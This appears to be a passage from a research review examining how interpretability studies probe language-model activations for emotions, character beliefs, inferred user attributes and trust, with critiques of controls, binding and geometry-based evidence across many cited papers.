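If a fear probe detects only the word "afraid", or only common settings for frightening stories, such as dark alleys, it is poor evidence that a model represents fear. Researchers have tried to rule out both possibilities by controlling which words and topics appear in their texts. How far they succeed depends on what the controls leave in, because the remaining words may still reveal the emotion even when the emotion words are gone.

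### How Anthropic extracted its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each combination of the 171 emotions and 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then took the mean differences described earlier. Because every emotion appears with every topic equally often, the topics add about the same amount to each emotion's average and largely cancel in the subtraction.

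This design controls the assigned topic but not the events in each story. For example, a writer asked to set a sad story at a birthday party may put an empty chair at the table. Empty chairs then appear more often in the sad stories than in the others, so the vector partly encodes them too.

The prompt also banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. Claude seems to follow this rule well. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had the same model write 205,200 new stories and checked 300 by hand. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used its name. Smaller models are less reliable. Barenholtz used stories by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from another replication, which discarded 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all for naming an emotion.

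Some later papers misdescribe the method. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from average activations over labelled groups of stories, but Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, attributes them to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many features without using labels. The difference matters because an average over a labelled group captures everything that distinguishes those stories from the rest, whether or not it relates to emotion.

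### Removing what neutral text has in common

The raw vectors did sometimes respond to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the *principal components* of the activations, which are the axes along which they vary most. They kept the leading axes $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that together explain half the variance, and subtracted from each emotion vector the part that lies along them:

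$$\tilde v = v - \sum_k (v \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along the first entry, the cleaned vector is (0, 4).

This removes features that vary a lot in neutral text, which might include formality or sentence structure, but it can't remove correlates that rarely appear there. Funerals and tears, for example, rarely come up in neutral dialogues, so the leading axes probably don't represent them, and they stay in the grief vector.

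The step has modest effects. In Claude it smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations, but the main findings held without it. Hollowell applied it to Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, where it removed 18% of the variance among the vectors and raised the correlation between their main axis and human ratings of pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tests it on two small Qwen models, with directions derived from human-labelled Reddit comments. The cleaned directions were better at recognising emotions in new text and closer to the valence direction, but they were not consistently better at predicting positive or negative sentiment. Khan and colleagues point out that neutral text may share some axes with sentiment, in which case the cleaning removes part of the signal.

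### Holding the words fixed

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from an unemployed person who has just received an eviction notice. They measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and the matching vector generally responded strongly. But "eviction" has unhappy associations, and some of the other messages contain phrases like "I want to scream", so a probe that only adds up the associations of individual words might also do well.

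Prompts in which only a number changes are a stricter test, because the associations of the individual words barely change. In the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the emotion vectors still respond to the dose. In the overdose prompt described earlier, early layers show no systematic difference at the digit. The "terrified" vector responds only after the model has combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

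In a similar test, a user says that their marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector responds differently to the two versions throughout the description of the party, but in early layers the difference is very small. Another similar test compares "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. In early layers, the vector responds about equally to both at the emotion word, but by the late layers its response to the negated version is close to zero. Poulis and colleagues found the same dependence on depth in truth probes.

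These results are the best evidence that the vectors respond to a text's meaning, not just its vocabulary. But they come from a small number of templates, and while they show that a vector moves in the right direction, they don't show how often it would be right about an arbitrary message.

### Checking the vectors on ordinary text

High accuracy on held-out data can mislead when the data come from the same source as the training data. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it. The probe chose among 15 emotions and was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% when the speaker stuck to a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing. They then searched a large collection of ordinary documents and found that the passages that activated the probe most contained little recognisable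 emotion. The activations were also very weak, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

Hollowell ran this kind of search for all 171 mean-difference vectors in Gemma, using 47,274 documents. Every vector responded more strongly to its own stories than to ordinary text, by a median of about two standard deviations, and the top passages were mostly emotional. But for 52.6% of the vectors, the single token with the highest activation was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors did only a little better than chance. Eight of the ten joy vectors peaked on the same token, a digit in an anonymised name.

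The fear vectors also overlapped heavily. Hollowell took the 20 strongest passages for each of 16 fear vectors and found only 72 different peak tokens across the 320 passages. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, which is reasonable for near-synonyms. But the whole group seemed to respond to racing hearts, and the strongest activations did not show finer distinctions between kinds of fear. Someone monitoring a model for a specific emotion should therefore not rely on the token with the highest activation, and perhaps not on a single vector either.

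### Vignettes without emotion words

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, built the controls into the texts. Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion only through what happens. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and an urn stands beside a photograph. The vignettes cover eight emotions, with three topics per emotion and four vignettes per topic. Grief, for example, follows a death, the ruin of a career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without emotional content. For comparison, Keeman used 80 descriptions from an existing dataset that contain emotion words like "devastated".

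Keeman trained linear probes on six models, with the following AUROCs at the best layer.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which of 8 emotions, with emotion words | Which of 8 emotions, no emotion words | Which of 8: trained with emotion words, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
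| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

Without emotion words, the probes still separate emotional from neutral text almost perfectly, within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Their performance at telling the eight emotions apart drops by 1% to 7%, with the largest drop in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models have two separable mechanisms: *affect reception*, which detects emotional content without needing keywords, and *emotion categorisation*, which identifies the specific emotion and partly depends on keywords.

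The results show that emotion probes detect more than emotion words. It is less clear whether they support two mechanisms. Choosing between two options is generally easier than choosing among eight, so a single mechanism could produce the same gap.

### What the perfect score could hide

An AUROC of 1.000 means that the 96 emotional vignettes differ reliably from the 96 neutral texts in some way. The difference could be emotion, but it could also be vividness, since the vignettes are vivid and the neutral texts are flat and procedural. Keeman therefore wrote 24 vivid neutral passages, on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and cave formations, with about the same length and sentence structure as the vignettes. The existing probe for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct gave these passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none of them as emotional.

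That deals with vividness, but Keeman deliberately left all human stakes, relationships, urgency and danger out of these passages, and the vignettes are full of them. The probe might therefore detect that something important is happening to a person, which is close to emotion but not the same. A surgeon can describe a risky operation with detachment, and a probe for emotion should distinguish that from a terrified relative's account. Even if high stakes are part of what makes a situation emotional, as some would argue, the result shows that the probe detects emotional situations but does not show whether it detects anyone's emotion.

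The eight-way scores have a different weakness. The five-fold test Keeman describes balances the emotions across folds but does not hold out whole topics, so a probe could label a bereavement vignette as grief because it had trained on other bereavement vignettes. Keeman addressed topics separately, with a permutation test of whether vignettes about the same emotion but different topics are more alike than vignettes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests, one for each combination of model and emotion, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest were two for grief, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.006.

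These null results leave open whether the categories hold across topics. Keeman estimates that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed. A reliable test would need about three times as many vignettes. In four of the six models, the activations also clustered more by source (vignettes or keyword-rich descriptions) than by emotion.

The loss of 1% to 7% also can't be attributed to keywords alone, because crowdworkers wrote the keyword-rich descriptions and a psychologist wrote the vignettes, so the two sets differ in style and content as well. Adding one emotion word to an otherwise identical vignette would isolate the effect. The same problem affects Keeman's comparison of transfer between the sets. Probes trained on vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on keyword-rich text, while probes trained on keyword-rich text scored 0.81 to 0.94 on vignettes. Keyword-rich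 text is easier for every probe, so transfer to it should look better even without the purer emotion signal that Keeman attributes to vignettes.

A single author wrote all the vignettes, and no panel of readers confirmed that they convey the intended emotions. This matters most for less obvious categories such as admiration, one of the eight emotions. Keeman's scheme treats admiration as an intense form of trust, the emotion on which the readers of Hemingway agreed least.

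### Patching and knockouts

To test whether the models use the information, Keeman copied activations from a run on keyword-rich text into a run on a vignette and recorded the effect on the model's answer. In the three models with reported figures, copying succeeded in seven of eight pairs with the same emotion and in all 17 pairs with different emotions. Keeman infers that the copied activations carry a general signal that the content is emotional, which then helps the model categorise the vignette correctly.

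This conclusion doesn't fit Keeman's definition of success, which is that the answer moves towards the emotion of the *source* text. By that definition, copying from a rage text into a grief vignette succeeds when the answer moves towards rage. The copied activations would then carry the specific emotion, which is the opposite of what Keeman infers. The copying may also have worked just because it transferred the answer itself, since Keeman copied the activations at the final position, where the model forms its answer. And seven of eight differs from 17 of 17 by only one failure, which would fall among the eight same-emotion pairs 32% of the time by chance.

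Keeman also switched off one layer component at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, removing the attention output of layer 9 cut accuracy by 92% on the vignettes and by 53% on the keyword-rich texts. Removing any one of 12 of the model's 16 attention layers cut accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20%, but only one layer had that large an effect on the keyword-rich texts. In the Gemma models, no attention layer had that large an effect on either. Keeman suggests that keywords let small models skip a longer computation. That is plausible, but removing almost any component will lower a small model's accuracy on a task it can barely do, and the experiment included no equally hard task without emotions for comparison.

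### What word associations can do

Keeman checked the vignettes for emotion vocabulary using a program with lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and it found almost none. "Urn" is not on any such list, yet it mostly appears near words about death. A control that removes emotion words therefore leaves many words associated with emotions.

Barenholtz measured how well emotions can be decoded from such associations. The static word vectors described earlier told emotions apart in stories that did not name them, even on topics that the training stories had not covered. They therefore passed both of the usual controls, although they ignore word order and context. The vector for the emotion's name alone, without any stories, provided much of the signal. Static vectors also separated sentences about pain from closely matched control sentences, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88.

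Language models often score higher than this, and Barenholtz treats static vectors as a floor, since a model trained on far more text will also learn richer associations. Scores on different texts aren't comparable, but Keeman has published the vignettes, so anyone could test static vectors on them. If those vectors reached 0.95 on the emotional and neutral texts, the perfect score would be much less interesting.

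### At what depth emotions become readable

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tracked emotion across layers on a much larger scale, using about 400,000 Reddit-style texts. Some were real comments, some were neutral comments that a model had rewritten to express an emotion, and some were synthetic. At each of five depths, they trained a classifier to choose between six emotions and neutral. Each classifier was a small two-layer neural network rather than a linear probe.

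| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 14% | 14% |
| 25% | 64% | 74% |
| 50% | 72% | 78% |
| 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Last layer | 79% | 77% |

Random guessing would be 14% accurate. The probes' accuracy rises quickly and peaks in the middle or later layers, but then falls by only about one percentage point. This agrees with Keeman's finding that probes for specific emotions do best at some depth.

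Zhang and Zhong read only the last token, and before the first layer the vector for that token contains nothing about the words before it. The 14% in the top row is therefore not evidence that words carry no emotional information until the model processes them. A classifier that averaged over all the tokens would have had access to the words' associations from the start, as Barenholtz's results show.

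Zhang and Zhong took their labels from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as one of the models they probed. They acknowledge that this may be circular, though the similar results for Llama make it less worrying. The probes could also have used text length, since the median text was 12 words long for surprise and 27 for sadness. Rewriting the comments was meant to change the emotion and keep the facts, so comparing versions of the same comment could have been a good control. Zhang and Zhong did not report such a test, and they pooled the rewritten comments with the other texts.

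### Arrangements that resemble human ratings

Researchers can also examine how emotion vectors lie relative to one another, rather than whether a probe classifies texts correctly. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of their 171 vectors and compared each emotion's position with ratings people gave emotion words in 1977. For the 45 emotions in both sets, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

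Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write a set of stories and then ran both models on both sets.

| Model studied | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
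| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last four rows give the best result from any layer, which flatters them somewhat, and they use a different set of human ratings.

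Valence replicates well. Arousal results depend more on which model generated the stories than on which model is being studied. In both small models, the correlation for arousal rises from about 0.2 on Apertus's stories to more than 0.4 on Gemma's. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and include more physical signs of excitement. A weak arousal axis may therefore reflect bland stories rather than a deficiency in the model being studied.

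The correlation for arousal also depends on the list of emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the components for random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single axis with a correlation above 0.54. Below layer 27 of Gemma's 46 layers, the correlation also changed sign between layers. For these reasons, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though 0.67 is nearly identical to Claude's correlation.

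The depth at which valence appears also varies. In Apertus-8B, the correlation is near zero for the first half of the layers and then climbs, while in Gemma-4-E4B it peaks early and collapses soon afterwards. But the overall arrangement of Gemma-4-E4B's vectors hardly changes during the collapse. The first principal component is only the axis with the most variation, so valence can stop matching that axis and still be present in the activations.

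Most of these stories come from language models, which may write about emotions in stereotyped ways. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, instead used Reddit comments labelled by people. They trained a probe for every pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that are hard to tell apart count as close. The map built from these distances matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. It was slightly curved, with strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both lying towards the intense end. Choi and Weber included only comments that the model had classified correctly, fewer than a fifth of the total, which may have made the map tidier than the full data would.

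### When all activations point the same way

The similarity of two vectors is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions from several small models and found no negative cosines between opposite emotions. Even in the model that separated "happy" and "sad" best, their cosine was 0.32.

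Jeong's explanation is that activations in these models all point in similar directions, whatever the text is about. The average cosine for 20 neutral factual sentences, which Jeong used as a baseline, was 0.69 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.81 in SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.99 in Gemma-3-1B. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Against a baseline of 0.81, a cosine of 0.32 indicates clear separation, while in Gemma-3-1B the activations for even unrelated sentences point in nearly the same direction.

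The choice of subtraction matters as well. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, which leaves in every vector whatever emotional texts have in common. Suppose this shared part has length $c$, that "happy" and "sad" add parts of length $d$ in opposite directions, and that these are at right angles to the shared part. Then

$$\cos(\text{happy}, \text{sad}) = \frac{c^2 - d^2}{c^2 + d^2}$$

With $c = 2$ and $d = 1$, the cosine is 0.6, although the two emotions have exactly opposite valence. Subtracting the average over all emotions, as was done for Claude, removes $c$ and changes the cosine to −1. In this simplified picture, a shared part 1.4 times as long as the valence part is enough to produce Jeong's 0.32. The positive cosines therefore don't prove that small models lack a valence axis. The negative cosines in Claude partly result from the subtraction, because vectors that sum to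 zero can't all point the same way.

### Why human-like geometry is weak evidence

A resemblance to human ratings supports the claim that a model represents emotions only if the resemblance would be surprising in a model that didn't. Sofroniew and colleagues treated it as a sanity check because they expected simple word embeddings to have a similar structure. Hollowell tested that expectation by repeating the whole extraction on Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs.

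| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of the whole arrangement to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Most of the arrangement is already present in the embeddings, before the first layer. The similarity to layer 31 averages 0.89 over the first twelve layers, hardly more than for the embeddings. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and stories about fear and stories about terror use similar words, so their average vectors are close together. This would happen whether or not the model can work out what a character feels. The human ratings don't help decide whether it can, because people were rating emotion words, and researchers had already recovered such ratings from static embeddings years earlier.

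Geometry is also weak evidence of how well a vector works on individual texts. Each of Claude's vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, and averages can be arranged sensibly even if the direction gives the wrong reading for many single messages. The Tylenol prompts are more informative than a correlation of 0.81 about whether a probe will work on one conversation at a time.

Arousal is the exception. It is almost absent from the embeddings but strong at layer 31, so the model's own processing must contribute most of it. However, it is also the axis that changes with the list of emotions and the author of the stories.

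## Decoding whose emotion it is and how people stand to one another

A probe might detect both distress and amusement in the message about the landlord and the sister, but not which one the user feels. *Binding* is the problem of connecting a property to whoever has it. A variable such as trust needs two bindings, one to the person who trusts and one to the person they trust.

### How models connect properties to their holders

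Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use shapes to illustrate the problem. A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle must keep track of which colour goes with which shape, and a list of the four words doesn't contain that information. By altering activations and observing the effect, they found that models attach matching vectors, called *binding IDs*, to words that belong together. They observed this in every sufficiently large model from two open families, Pythia and LLaMA.

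A simplified version shows how a probe can miss this information. Suppose Anna is calm and Ben is angry. The model adds $b_1$ to its activations for "Anna" and "calm", and $b_2$ to those for "Ben" and "angry". The average over the four words is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{Anna} + \text{calm} + \text{Ben} + \text{angry} + 2b_1 + 2b_2)$$

If Anna is angry and Ben is calm, $b_1$ goes to "Anna" and "angry" instead, but the average is the same. Averaging over tokens, a common step in finding emotion directions, can therefore erase the binding even when the model has stored it. Real models also copy information between tokens, so some of the binding information probably survives averaging.

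Binding also depends on the order in which people, objects and attributes appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes this order and showed that the subspace plays a causal role in binding. A probe that seems to detect that Anna is calm may therefore be detecting that the first person mentioned is calm. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that, at least in short sentences, probes can read the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the model's vector for the full stop.

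### The present speaker and the other speaker

In many chats, the user's emotion and the emotion of a fitting reply are the same, so it's unclear which one a probe detects. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages where the two should differ, such as one from a user who has had sharp chest pains for weeks and isn't worried. Emotion readings at the colon before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings on the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Readings at the colon seem to reflect the emotion of the coming reply more than the user's.

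They also tested people who are only mentioned. In 16 scenarios, one sentence gave two people different emotions and a later sentence referred back to both. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the value of the "calm" vector was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently retrieved the friend's emotion. Because the first sentence named both emotions, this tests whether the model can retrieve a stated emotion, not whether it can infer what someone feels.

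The largest experiment used dialogues between a person and an AI. Sofroniew and colleagues assigned each speaker an emotion at random and had Claude write 6 to 10 exchanges that made both emotions clear without naming them. They computed four sets of directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

The directions for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The directions for the other party's emotion also resembled each other in the two cases. But the current speaker's directions were nearly at right angles to the other party's. The pattern was the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant. The model therefore seems to represent emotions relative to whose turn it is, with no special directions for the assistant. A monitor for angry users would have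 to switch directions whenever the speaker changes.

The right angles alone are weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The similarity across characters is more informative, and so is the arrangement of the 171 emotions, which is much the same in both sets. For example, fear is close to anxiety and far from calm in both.

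It is less clear that the other-speaker directions represent the other person's emotion. The activations come from turns when the present speaker is replying to that person, and a reply to someone angry tends to contain apologies. The "other speaker is angry" direction is closest to the present speaker's "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" directions, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered with it after the greeting "Hi, Claude", the model apologised to a user who had expressed no anger. Steering with "other speaker is afraid" produced reassurance. Some other results made little sense. For example, steering with "other speaker is surprised" led the model to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

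Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions partly encode how the current speaker might react. Randomly assigning emotions can't remove this component, because a reply to an angry person is addressed to someone angry whatever the replier feels. A cleaner test would take the activations from replies with identical wording, as in the anniversary party example.

### The failed search for a lasting state

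The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the current words, whereas someone who has received terrible news usually stays sad even while discussing the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that would detect a speaker's emotional state at every token, whether or not it was relevant at that moment.

The 15-emotion probe described earlier did well on held-out dialogues. Its training dialogues were of five kinds, each with a preamble that described a character's emotional state. Accuracy was 71% when the character expressed the emotion naturally, 76% both when they hid it and when they were writing a story, 83% when they were discussing other people, and 39% when they stuck to a neutral topic. But the probe failed on ordinary documents, so Sofroniew and colleagues declined to treat these scores as evidence of a lasting state.

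The scores are also suspicious because a probe for emotion should do best when the character shows the emotion openly, but this one did better when the character hid it. The preamble may explain this. In an example from a related dataset, the preamble states that a character is privately "desperate", so a probe could succeed by detecting that word as the model carries it forward. Ordinary documents rarely include such a label.

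A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe misses. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may be nonlinear, or that the model may store it with earlier tokens and look it up through attention when needed. The "her" example fits the second suggestion. Factual targets differ because the end of a sentence is a natural place for the model to represent whether the sentence is true, while it may not represent a mood at any particular token until the mood becomes relevant.

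The search did find the "deflected" emotions mentioned earlier. For these, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which a character has one emotion and displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of emotions. They labelled each dialogue with the hidden emotion, but the resulting directions captured the act of hiding it and responded to denials such as "I am not angry". When they steered with the direction for hidden fear, a character who owed $30,000 to a man threatening to kill him insisted that he was not afraid of anything.

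### What a character believes

Studies of belief also have to separate one person's state from another's, but they have more reliable labels because a story can settle what a character believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and trained linear probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B to predict whether the statement is true and, separately, whether Noor believes it.

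Linear probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. On most heads, they predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but on a group in the middle layers they exceeded 80% accuracy. Noor believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. Neither fact alone predicts her belief, and a linear probe that could only add the two would get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The best heads therefore seem to contain the combined result, though Zhu and colleagues found them by searching more than a thousand heads.

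They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes and asked the model what the character believes. The table shows the share of correct answers when the character saw the change, when the character missed it, and when the model had to get both versions of a story right.

| Direction added | Mistral-7B: saw | Mistral-7B: missed | Mistral-7B: both | DeepSeek-7B: saw | DeepSeek-7B: missed | DeepSeek-7B: both |
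|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Character believes it | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| It is false | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Character believes it and it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering towards "character believes it" did almost nothing in Mistral, although the same variable could be decoded accurately from some heads. The direction that worked came from a four-way probe for both perspectives together, and it pushes towards cases where the character is mistaken. This is another case where accurate decoding didn't guarantee effective steering, and it suggests that a direction for one person's state may need to be defined by contrast with someone else's.

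But the improvement may not reflect better tracking of beliefs. Without steering, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew everything, and steering it towards "mistaken" would correct that bias. In DeepSeek, the same steering raised accuracy for characters who missed the change and lowered it for those who saw it, so the share of stories with both answers right rose by only one percentage point.

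Later work has extended these findings. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that some attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, which also processes video, encode a character's beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) attributed belief tracking to a mechanism it calls "lookbacks".

### What the model infers about the user

In a chat, the other party is usually the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked in Llama-2-Chat-13B for a "user model" covering age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with these labels were scarce, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models role-play users with each attribute.

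They trained two sets of logistic regression probes. For the *reading* probes, they appended "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) to the conversation and took the activation at the last token. For the *control* probes, they used the last token of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer an ordinary request. They then used each set to steer the model's answers to 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 judged whether pairs of answers steered towards opposite attributes matched those attributes.

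| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Decoding accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes decode slightly better and the control probes steer better on every attribute. A similar gap appeared for truth between two methods of finding a direction, but here the method is the same and only the token position differs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they are trained on activations from many different tasks, while the reading probes are trained on activations from the single task of naming an attribute.

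The decoding scores are weak evidence of a user model. *How High Is 0.6?* ran its wording-only classifier on the same conversations and got 92% to 98%, matching the reading probes within the margin of error. The role-play instructions asked for conversations that reflect the attribute, so the wording reveals it. Chen and colleagues take the rise in the probes' accuracy with depth as a sign that the probes use more than the raw text. But the probes read only the final token, which at first holds nothing about the conversation, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the probes used only the raw text. A harder test would train probes on one model's conversations and test them on another's, where the wording-only classifier drops to between 76% and 90%.

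Steering provides better evidence. When Chen and colleagues steered the model toward low user status and asked about travel to Hawaii, it answered that there were no direct flights, though it had offered some before steering. The directions clearly affect how the model tailors its answers. However, a direction that only made answers sound more upmarket would also pass GPT-4's comparison, regardless of what the model had inferred about the user.

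Newer studies have added controls. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes in three newer open models and tests a random direction at the same range of strengths. *VISTA* (2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers, uses them to steer the model's choices, and compares the result with steering by another respondent's profile. That control suits binding because it changes only whose information is used, not what kind it is. By this measure, steering had about twice the effect of putting the same answers in the prompt on one dataset and about five times on another.

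A representation of a user can also describe only how someone wrote about them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that activations for written profiles of readers formed well-separated groups, but these reflected the language of the profiles rather than the readers' tastes. When the study compared such groups with the genres that 1,500 users had reviewed, the match was 0.0008 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

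### Three things a trust probe can measure

A "trust" direction might represent one person's trust in another, the trustworthiness of a text, or just the concept of trust. Two studies from early 2026 show that a direction can easily represent one of these without the others.

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used linear probes to predict whether readers found a text trustworthy. The texts were 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings of 3 or more counted as trustworthy. The study trained a probe on every attention head of three models, and the best head in each model reached 66.9% accuracy in Mistral-7B, 66.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 61.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

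Each score comes from the best of several hundred or more heads in its model, tested on about 280 accounts. If the two classes were equally common, the best of that many randomly guessing probes would score close to 60% by luck, and more if one class were larger. The Qwen result is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while the other two are probably real but modest. Yeo and colleagues could also decode fairness, certainty and joy from the same heads, which they connect to psychological theories of trust. But readers may simply find accounts of pleasant, fair purchases more believable. The probe predicts a reader's opinion of an account's author, and the account itself need not involve anyone trusting anyone else. Yeo and colleagues did not use the probe for steering.

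Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, came closer to studying trust between people. They had GPT-4o write one-line stories about two software engineers, Katherine and Alice. For each concept, 100 stories showed it and 100 showed its opposite, first from Katherine towards Alice and then the reverse. They ran the stories through GPT-J-6B, an older open model, averaged the activations over all tokens and layers, and took the difference of means.

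They then compared the vector for Katherine's trust in Alice with vectors for ideas from five theories of trust. The cosine was 0.92 for confidence and 0.85 for Alice's competence, but −0.14 for Alice's benevolence and −0.85 for Katherine's willingness to take a risk to help Alice. Castelfranchi's theory, which describes trust as beliefs about whether someone is competent, willing and predictable, had the highest average, 0.73.

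Although the stories specify who trusts whom, these cosines mostly measure how the concept of trust relates to other concepts. High values are also common in this set-up, with about a fifth of all pairs among 60 general concepts exceeding 0.6. Debnath and colleagues also built a vector for Alice's trust in Katherine, but they don't discuss how it compares with the vector for Katherine's trust in Alice. If the two were nearly identical, the vectors would represent trust as a topic, with no information about who trusts whom. This is a serious possibility because the method averages over all tokens.

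### Closeness, power, status and politeness

*REFLECT* (2026), a system for analysing tone, treats emotion as one participant's state and politeness as dependent on the distance and power between speaker and hearer. There seem to be few activation probes for relational variables such as politeness, which recent work mostly labels or measures in text. *The Shape of Power* (2026) defines labels for dialogues, including whether the speakers know each other, whether their goals conflict and whether they are family, friends or colleagues. *HumT DumT* (2025) measures warmth, status and social distance with contrasting pairs of words such as "demand" and "ask". Both papers could provide training data for probes.

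The most closely related activation studies have narrower targets. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), for example, steered outputs in nine languages towards formal or informal wording, and about 90% of them stayed in the intended language. Informal wording often accompanies closeness, but strangers can use it too, and old friends can write formally.

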